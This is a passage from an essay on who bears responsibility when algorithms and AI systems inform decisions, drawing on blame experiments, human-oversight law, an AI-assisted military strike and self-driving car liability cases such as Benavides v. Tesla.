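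Two survey experiments tested whether the American public reacts this way. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions before analysing the results. In the first experiment, about 2,800 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The man then caused another drunken crash and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison, and the judge had either followed the advice or defied it.

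Compared with a judge who decided alone, participants put slightly more blame on one who followed the algorithm (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or defied it (by about 6 per cent). Advice from a probation officer had much the same effects. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. When the researchers repeated the main comparisons with about 1,400 new people, the effects were in the same direction but too small to be statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm had no general effect on blame.

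The second experiment hints at why following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. When he had followed it, participants were more likely to say that he should have relied on his own judgement, and those who said so blamed him more. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed a defiant judge about a third more than those with the least.

Both experiments covered only a mistaken release, so the results don't show how people respond to a mistaken imprisonment, where nobody can know what the defendant would have done if he had been free.

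### Experiments with money at stake

Rating someone's blame costs nothing. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, made people pay to punish. Their decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, from a person or from the language model GPT-4, to choose one option or the other. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 points of their own on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. On average, they spent this much on punishing the selfish choice:

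| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

The figure for decision-makers who had received no advice was 5.41. Bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it. The source of the advice made no detectable difference to the punishment, although the same participants held selfish decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's.

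In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) studied people who handed over a task completely. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room for the rest. The experimenters picked one answer at random, and a third person received extra money only if it was correct. That person could raise or lower the chooser's earnings by up to four euros.

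In the machine group, choosers received an average reward of €0.85 after a wrong answer if they had relied on their own work and €1.30 if they had delegated to the machine. Delegating to a human made almost no difference (€0.73 for own work and €0.83 for delegating). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but the evidence is thin. The effect in the machine group only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested the two groups separately without reporting whether the effects differed.

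### Experiments on shared responsibility

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people read about a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member had caused the mistake. Participants imagined being on the team in some studies and judged someone else on it in others.

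Participants consistently held the human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. For example, when they imagined themselves in a team that had discriminated, they rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 with an AI partner and 41 with a human one. Across the studies, the difference ranged from 7 to 14 points. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, and a mediation analysis suggests that this explains at least part of the difference. How much mind they saw in the AI did not help to explain it.

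The team did not preregister these studies, but the result appeared in all four. Real employees might be less willing to accept responsibility, because a bank employee who takes the blame for a loan could lose her job, a risk that participants did not face with an imaginary loan.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, studied how people assign responsibility to AI. They used real bail cases from Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In one experiment, 200 people read about an AI or a human judge advising the judge who decided the case. In the other, 194 people read about an AI or a human making the decision. Each participant saw eight defendants and rated eight kinds of responsibility.

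Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, but neither very much. They saw the human as having more authority, more of the necessary skill and more of a duty to protect defendants or prevent crime. Answerability, meaning having to justify one's actions, got the highest ratings for both AI and humans, with no detectable difference between the two as decision-makers. In the experiment on advice, the judge always followed the adviser's recommendation, but Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, so their results don't show whether the judge escaped any blame.

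### Why the results differ

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experiments asked different people about different relationships:

| Experiment | Who judges | The AI's role | Measure | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys about judges | The public | Adviser | Blame | No reliable change |
| Leib and colleagues | The public | Adviser | Costly punishment | Same as with a human adviser |
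| Feier and colleagues | The person affected | Does the task | Reward or deduction | Slightly more lenient treatment |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Team members and observers | Partner | Responsibility | More than with a human partner |
| Lima and colleagues | The public | Adviser or decision-maker | Eight kinds of responsibility | Not measured for the judge who took advice |

When an AI only advises, the human still makes the choice, so people have an obvious person to blame. Someone who delegates the whole task chooses only to delegate, which may have been sensible even if the result is bad. This could explain why only Feier and colleagues found any sign that people can escape blame by using an AI.

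It also matters that Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, who can share the blame, while the surveys compared a judge who had advice with one who had none. It is quite possible that an AI doesn't add to the blame a person would face alone, but reduces it less than a colleague would.

A person's official role may also affect how much others blame them. Bad advice partly excused Leib's decision-makers, who were ordinary people playing a game for money. It did not excuse the judge, perhaps because the public sees judging as the judge's own job. The surveys are therefore the best guide to courts, and they suggest that using an algorithm won't protect a judge from much blame.

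### Blame and the decision to adopt an algorithm

Decision-makers act on the blame they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases when the algorithm's recommendation was lenient. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the recommendation supported their decision. If so, they are expecting a protection that the surveys did not find. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to overrule an AI system that flagged a pupil as possibly suicidal, because of the potential liability. His fear may be more realistic, since a court can treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence regardless of public opinion.

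If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should be most willing to hand over unpleasant decisions. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested this with 288 young professionals and students, most of them German. Participants imagined being a manager who had to forecast the performance of ten employees. Some read that the forecasts would decide who got promoted, and others that they would decide who got dismissed. All participants could leave the forecasts to an algorithm about as accurate as they were.

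Only 23 per cent of participants delegated to the algorithm. The rate was 25 per cent for dismissals and 21 per cent for promotions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Watching the algorithm make practice forecasts, including its errors, made a bigger difference. Fifteen per cent of those who had watched delegated, compared with 30 per cent of those who had not. This fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found about seeing an algorithm err. The experiment is a weak test of blame avoidance, however, because the employees were imaginary and nobody would be angry with the manager.

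Feier's participants had to answer to a real person, and they didn't use the machine to avoid blame either. Fifty-six per cent delegated when the agent was a machine and 46 per cent when it was human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main predictor of delegation was believing they had done badly on the puzzles. Leib and colleagues cite research by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms.

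An algorithm can leave the person who has to use it worse off, because she gives up some control over the decision but keeps the blame. If she also fears that overruling a score will count against her, she has a reason to prefer having no score. Parole officers and clinicians may therefore resist using an algorithm partly to protect themselves, even when they believe it is accurate.

The head of her agency has different incentives. He can take credit for a modern, objective system, and when it fails he can say that a human made the final decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gives the example of the Austrian Public Employment Service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as only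 a "second opinion" that a human had to review.

### What a reviewer needs to be responsible

A reviewer who signs off on an algorithm's output is blameworthy only if she meets the same control and knowledge conditions as anyone else. For someone checking an algorithm, these conditions amount to four practical requirements.

To control the decision, the person who approves an algorithm's output needs both the authority to reject it without risking her job and the time to review each case. A caseworker whose manager questions every override, but never an approval, has less authority than her job description suggests. An official with 240 files to approve in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which may be enough to read the score but not the file.

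To meet the knowledge condition, the reviewer needs information that the algorithm did not use or may have got wrong. If she sees only the score, she has nothing to check it against. She also needs to know how often the algorithm fails and in what kinds of cases. Finally, she must be able to tell its errors from its correct answers, which is harder than it sounds.

Suppose an algorithm gets 80 cases in 100 right. A reviewer catches half of its 20 errors, which sounds useful, but she also overrules one in five of its correct answers. She corrects 10 decisions and spoils 16, so that only 74 are right in the end. In general, a reviewer improves a set of yes-or-no decisions only if

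*share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct answers overruled × accuracy*

When an algorithm gets 80 in 100 cases right, a reviewer who catches half the errors will still add more errors than she removes if she overrules more than one in eight of the correct answers. If the algorithm gets 95 in 100 right, the limit is about one in 38. Reviewing therefore becomes harder as the algorithm improves, unless the reviewer improves too. This is a version of Grove and Meehl's argument about experts who overrule formulas, but here deciding when to overrule is the expert's whole job.

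A reviewer who lacks one of these things may still deserve some blame. If she could have asked for the error rate but didn't, she should have known it. If she took the job knowing that two minutes was too little, she resembles the driver with epilepsy, who was at fault for choosing to drive. But her blame is for accepting a bad arrangement, and the person who designed it usually deserves more.

### Green's case against oversight rules

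Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds that between them they call for reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, to understand how it works, and to weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

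He argues that the first group is easy to evade, since an agency can add someone who approves everything. He objects to the rest because reviewers do badly even when the agency means well. In the experiments he reviews, people typically overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and seeing how a model works can make them worse at noticing its mistakes. Many also show automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated systems and check less carefully, which persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. London police using live facial recognition believed about three times as many of its matches as were correct.

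American judges often overrule risk scores, but Green reports that in several jurisdictions they did so mainly to jail people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial gaps in detention.

This field evidence shows that judges do override the algorithm, but it is harder to show that each override was a mistake. A judge may know about a threat that the score leaves out, and once she has jailed the defendant, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The racial pattern is harder to justify, because if judges were only adding relevant facts, those facts would have to count against Black defendants more often than against white defendants with the same score. That is possible, but a court that relies on judges to correct an algorithm's biases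 ought to check.

Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, and he is right that the court can't praise scores for improving sentencing while insisting that they change no sentences. But a score could properly change the sentence in a close case without having affected Loomis's, so the ruling on his sentence is not contradictory.

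Not all the evidence supports Green's pessimism. Oversight can work, although an agency shouldn't assume that it will. Green cites a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and overrode many of its errors. He also mentions a promising technique in which reviewers must reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

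Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval before using it. He argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only because someone will catch its errors, they should improve it or stop using it. The proposal would also move responsibility to the people who choose the system, who have more time and information than anyone reviewing a single case. However, it would be slow, and it would be fair to apply the same test to the human decisions the algorithm replaces.

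### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closer to meeting the four requirements than most of the rules Green examined. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in law enforcement, hiring, education and credit assessment. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

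The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article mentions automation bias by name, and overseers must be able to remain aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

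The two articles cover the reviewer's authority and information well, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing each case or the proportion of errors she should catch. Knowing about automation bias may not help her much if Green is right that the bias persists after training. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively".

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk rules will follow in 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

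### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This person is usually the nearest human operator, and blaming them protects the technology's reputation. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, notes in its account of her work that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally". An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

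Unlike a responsibility gap, a moral crumple zone has someone to blame, but that person doesn't deserve it. Blaming them may hide either a real responsibility gap or the organisation's guilt. Nyilasy's experiments suggest how this can happen even when the company doesn't try to shift the blame. If people don't know who caused a mistake, and they see the machine as merely carrying out its role, they blame the human working alongside it.

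Green describes a possible case of misplaced blame in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's vendors blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use an unreliable technology.

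The officers don't fit Elish's description perfectly. Green doesn't suggest that they lacked the time or authority to investigate further, and he accepts that they could have been more thorough. If they knew how unreliable the matches were, they had good reason to check this one. They can deserve blame for a careless arrest while the chief deserves more for a system that made such arrests likely. Elish's term "crumple zone" applies in Detroit to the claim that the officers' failure alone explained the arrest.

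Elish's idea can also excuse operators too easily. Anyone who approves an algorithm's output could claim to be a crumple zone, just as anyone who builds an algorithm could claim a responsibility gap. The four requirements help separate real cases from excuses. A reviewer who had the authority, time, information and skill to catch an error but didn't bother to look is not wronged when people blame her.

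### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one American missile struck the school.

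American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to hit a target, and suggests how to do it. Nobody disputes that Maven speeds up the work, but people disagree about whether it contributed to the attack on the school and who is to blame if it did.

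In one account that emphasizes the AI's role, EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan newsletter post whose headline overstates its evidence. It adds, also from Bloomberg's investigation, that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly cited overreliance on AI, but also flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

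Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead emphasizes human responsibility. Public information and satellite images showed that the site contained a school, with new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. Military experts told Semafor that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

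A third account puts the failure higher up. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence. An official quoted by the Californian television station KEYT said that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

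The American government has not given a full account of its own. The White House said early on that its forces had hit only legitimate military targets. By July, according to the Associated Press, the administration had neither directly accepted blame for what happened at the school nor released its findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. "Humans, not AI" and "overreliance on AI" can describe the same event, because people decide to rely on a system. Petraeus may well be right about the final decision, but that doesn't settle who was responsible for the deaths. If the person who approved the strike saw only old information that showed a military base, she had the authority to stop it but no apparent reason to. Blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone, whether the error came from an outdated database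 or an AI system.

If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, anyone who saw them and went ahead knew that the intelligence might be wrong, and anyone who told others to go ahead also had control. Time may have been short, too. According to Semafor, Maven lets people plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders who use that speed to set a pace their reviewers can't match share responsibility for whatever goes unchecked.

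The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that US Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This is a reasonable response to the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a suggestion that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This might have flagged the school in Minab, but a reviewer would still need time to look at the flag, and a commander would need to be willing to stop the strike because of it.

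## Self-driving cars: dividing fault between driver, machine and maker

A person supervising a partly automated car may have only a second or two to prevent a crash, which can be even less time than someone has to approve a target or a risk score. Courts and legislatures have also had to work out in detail how to divide fault for a crash between the driver, the machine and the company that made it. People looking for a model of how to assign responsibility for algorithmic decisions are likely to start with self-driving cars.

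### Cars that assist and cars that drive

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Tesla's Autopilot, at Level 2, steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and stay ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them. Waymo's robotaxis, at Level 4, drive themselves within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, with no one in the driver's seat.

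The driver of a Level 2 car has the job of preventing a crash. She has full authority over the car and can see the road, so if it crashes, she meets most of the conditions for blame. But staying alert is hard when the car goes for hours without making a mistake. A robotaxi passenger has no such job and is no more responsible for the driving than someone on a bus. Any fault must lie with the companies that built, run or maintain the vehicle, or with other people on the road.

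### One mistake or two

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of a car. The primary driver drove, while the secondary driver monitored the primary and could override it. Having a machine drive while a human monitors resembles Autopilot. Toyota's Guardian, which steps in only for emergency manoeuvres, resembles the reverse arrangement.

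A pedestrian died in every story. In the one-error version, the primary driver stayed on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the two-error version, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve away. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

When there was only one error, people blamed whoever made it. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the driver at fault scored about 64 points more than the other, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. When both made an error, the machine's score (blame and causation combined) depended on whether it had a human partner:

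| Who controls the car | Machine's score, first study | Machine's score, second study |
|---|---|---|
| A machine alone | – | 75.6 |
| Two machines | 68.0 | – |
| A machine drives, a human monitors | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| A human drives, a machine monitors | 53.4 | 48.5 |

Part of this drop may be reasonable. When a machine drives alone, no one else can share the blame, and people may assume that one company is responsible for both machines. But in both studies, participants blamed the humans about 17 points more than the machines for the same mistakes. Nyilasy's experiments on bank teams found a similar pattern.

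The gap varied widely. It was 3.6 points out of 100 when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 10.7 points when participants read what looked like a newspaper article. When the researchers repeated the newspaper study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points. That last result is the best guide to public opinion. It is statistically significant, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups in the sample blamed the human more, but the gap is very small.

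Awad and colleagues expect juries to be biased towards clearing the manufacturer when both the driver and the car make mistakes. Companies would then have too little reason to make their cars safer, so the researchers suggest that governments may have to set safety standards. They point out that American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants before the 1960s, because people blamed crashes on bad driving. It took regulation to establish that carmakers must design cars to limit injuries in a crash.

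### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show playing on her phone and looked up too late.

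As in the two-error stories, both the machine and the human failed. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

This fits the experiment, and the crash couldn't have influenced the first two studies, because the researchers had collected that data in 2017, before it happened. But it is weak evidence about juries. No jury compared Vasquez's fault with Uber's, and it is usually easier to prove that one person neglected her duty than that a company committed a crime. Vasquez is also not a clear case of a moral crumple zone, since she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision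 of its drivers. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury compared a driver's fault with Tesla's after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The undisputed facts are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

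McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he accepted that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither sounded a warning nor braked. The owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let them turn it on on county roads like this one. McGee had also collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access.

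McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier, so only Tesla was on trial. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things: software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also attacked the name "Autopilot", as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the exact sums that Tesla has to pay:

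| Damages | Jury's full figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| For Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| For Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | | $242.57 million |

Tesla owes only its third of the compensatory damages, which make up for a loss. The jury imposed punitive damages, which are a penalty, on Tesla alone. It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most states, according to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault for his own injuries would have collected nothing.

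In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash because he had his foot on the accelerator and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped on its own. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake when nothing is there, and the car behind may hit it.

These are good answers to the complaint about braking, but they are less convincing on the other two. The car could have refused to run Autopilot on that road, or locked McGee out for good after a dozen strikeouts, without overriding his foot on the accelerator. He might still have reached for the phone. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would be speculative to say otherwise, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But McGee testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and without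 Autopilot he would have had more reason to watch the road.

Tesla could not have predicted this crash, but it had McGee's strikeouts on record, so, like the driver with epilepsy, it had good reason to know the risk. The company should have been checking such records, if it wasn't already.

The punitive award is harder to defend. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of a "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter", and Tesla says a state appeal court rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record earlier in 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the penalty has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible, but the percentages compare Tesla's fault with McGee's and don't measure how bad Tesla's conduct was in itself. A company could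 behave appallingly and still bear only a third of the fault if the driver behaved even worse. The better objection is that Tesla was at most careless. Whatever the right amount, punitive damages at least give a target other than the driver to people who want to see someone punished, which is the wish behind Danaher's retribution gap.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court in July to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the total to about $170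 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported in September that Tesla had settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death.

### The verdict and the prediction

The jury gave the human twice as much of the fault as the company. Participants in the experiment also blamed the human more, but by a smaller margin. Converted into shares, their ratings give a human who fails to correct a machine's driving between 51 and 56 per cent of the blame, depending on the study. The conversion is rough, because the ratings did not have to add up to 100. McGee's conduct could explain the difference without any bias in favour of machines, since he was travelling at 62 miles per hour with his eyes on the floor, while the imaginary drivers only failed to swerve.

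But Tesla was far from absolved, and a jury inclined to excuse manufacturers would hardly have added $200 million. The jurors may have differed from the experiment's participants because they were judging different things. The experiment's stories described the last moments before a crash, so participants judged how well each party drove. The plaintiffs in Florida made the jury consider Tesla's much earlier decisions about where Autopilot would work and how closely it would watch the driver. A juror could believe both that McGee drove terribly and that Tesla had made it too easy for him to do so. If juries regularly hear about such decisions, trials may correct much of the bias that Awad and colleagues fear.

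One verdict can't establish that. Two California juries cleared Tesla in 2023 in cases about Autopilot crashes, and most other claims have ended without a trial. The Florida jury also heard about more than the car's design. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers dwelt on Elon Musk's promises about self-driving, other crashes, and the company's handling of the crash data, and says the court had found no bad faith over the data. Electrek reports that in October 2025, after the trial, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations because an outside researcher had recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Some of the $200 million may therefore reflect anger at what Tesla did after the crash.

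### When nobody is driving

Juries divide fault after a crash, but legislatures have begun to assign it in advance for cars that drive themselves. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this in particular detail. Under the Act, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for the way it drives. The person in the driver's seat, called the "user in charge", commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and she must take over when the car signals her to. Her immunity ends once she has had a fair amount of time to do so. On journeys with no user in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

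The immunity covers only criminal offences. Compensation comes under a 2018 law, which makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Much of the Act depends on further regulations. The government announced in June 2025 that it plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so British drivers can't yet rely on the immunity.

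The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. They must still prove that the product was defective, which is difficult with complex software, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This resolves much of Matthias's worry about machines that learn, since a manufacturer can owe compensation for behaviour it did not intend. But unless a member state has removed the defence, a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

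In the United States, liability for robotaxi crashes is mostly a matter of state law. Texas treats the owner of the self-driving system as the car's operator under traffic law. California's police long had no way to ticket a car without a driver. When officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only tell the company. Since July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. People injured by robotaxis rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, and they often settle.

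A company that settles with a crash victim may still have to answer for how it reported the crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her, but California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials believed it had held back video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator.

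### Payment and reasons

Under these laws, a victim can get compensation without anyone finding a person to blame, and the cost still gives manufacturers a reason to make safer cars. The same approach could work for some harms from algorithmic decisions, such as a court jailing someone because a clerk entered the wrong criminal record into a risk formula.

Most mistaken forecasts are harder to compensate people for than car crashes, because nobody can identify the mistakes. Suppose a court detains 100 people who each have a 30 per cent chance of committing a crime if released. About 70 would have committed no crime, but no one can tell which 70. The state can compensate all 100 or none, but not only those it detained unnecessarily. For the same reason, an agency doesn't learn from these mistakes as a carmaker learns from crashes, and it pays no compensation for them.

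Product liability law also excludes much of the harm that a bad judgement causes. The EU directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but according to its preamble, discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. A woman refused a loan because of faulty software would therefore get nothing under it. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

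Even full compensation would miss part of what a prisoner may be owed. The robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco had not judged her. She was entitled to payment and to safer cars, and she may well have wanted to know what went wrong, which an honest engineer could tell her. A car that chose whom to hit would be a closer parallel to the prisoner's case. Awad and colleagues cite a German ethics commission that would prohibit cars from sacrificing uninvolved people to save others.

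A man refused parole because of a risk score has been judged too dangerous to release. Even if he learns which facts produced the score, he may dispute the result, arguing for instance that a conviction at 17 should not count against him at 40. To respond, someone has to consider whether he is right and have the power to change the decision if he is. Paying him for the extra months in prison would not settle whether the state owes him that review.

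## Predicting violence: errors, thresholds and who answers for them

When a parole board refuses to release a man because he is too dangerous, it relies on a forecast of what he would do outside. Similar forecasts help decide who gets bail, which psychiatric patients can go home and which victims of domestic abuse get police protection. A forecast can mark a harmless person as dangerous (a false positive) or clear a dangerous one (a false negative). With any given method, an agency can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

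### Three ways to judge how dangerous someone is

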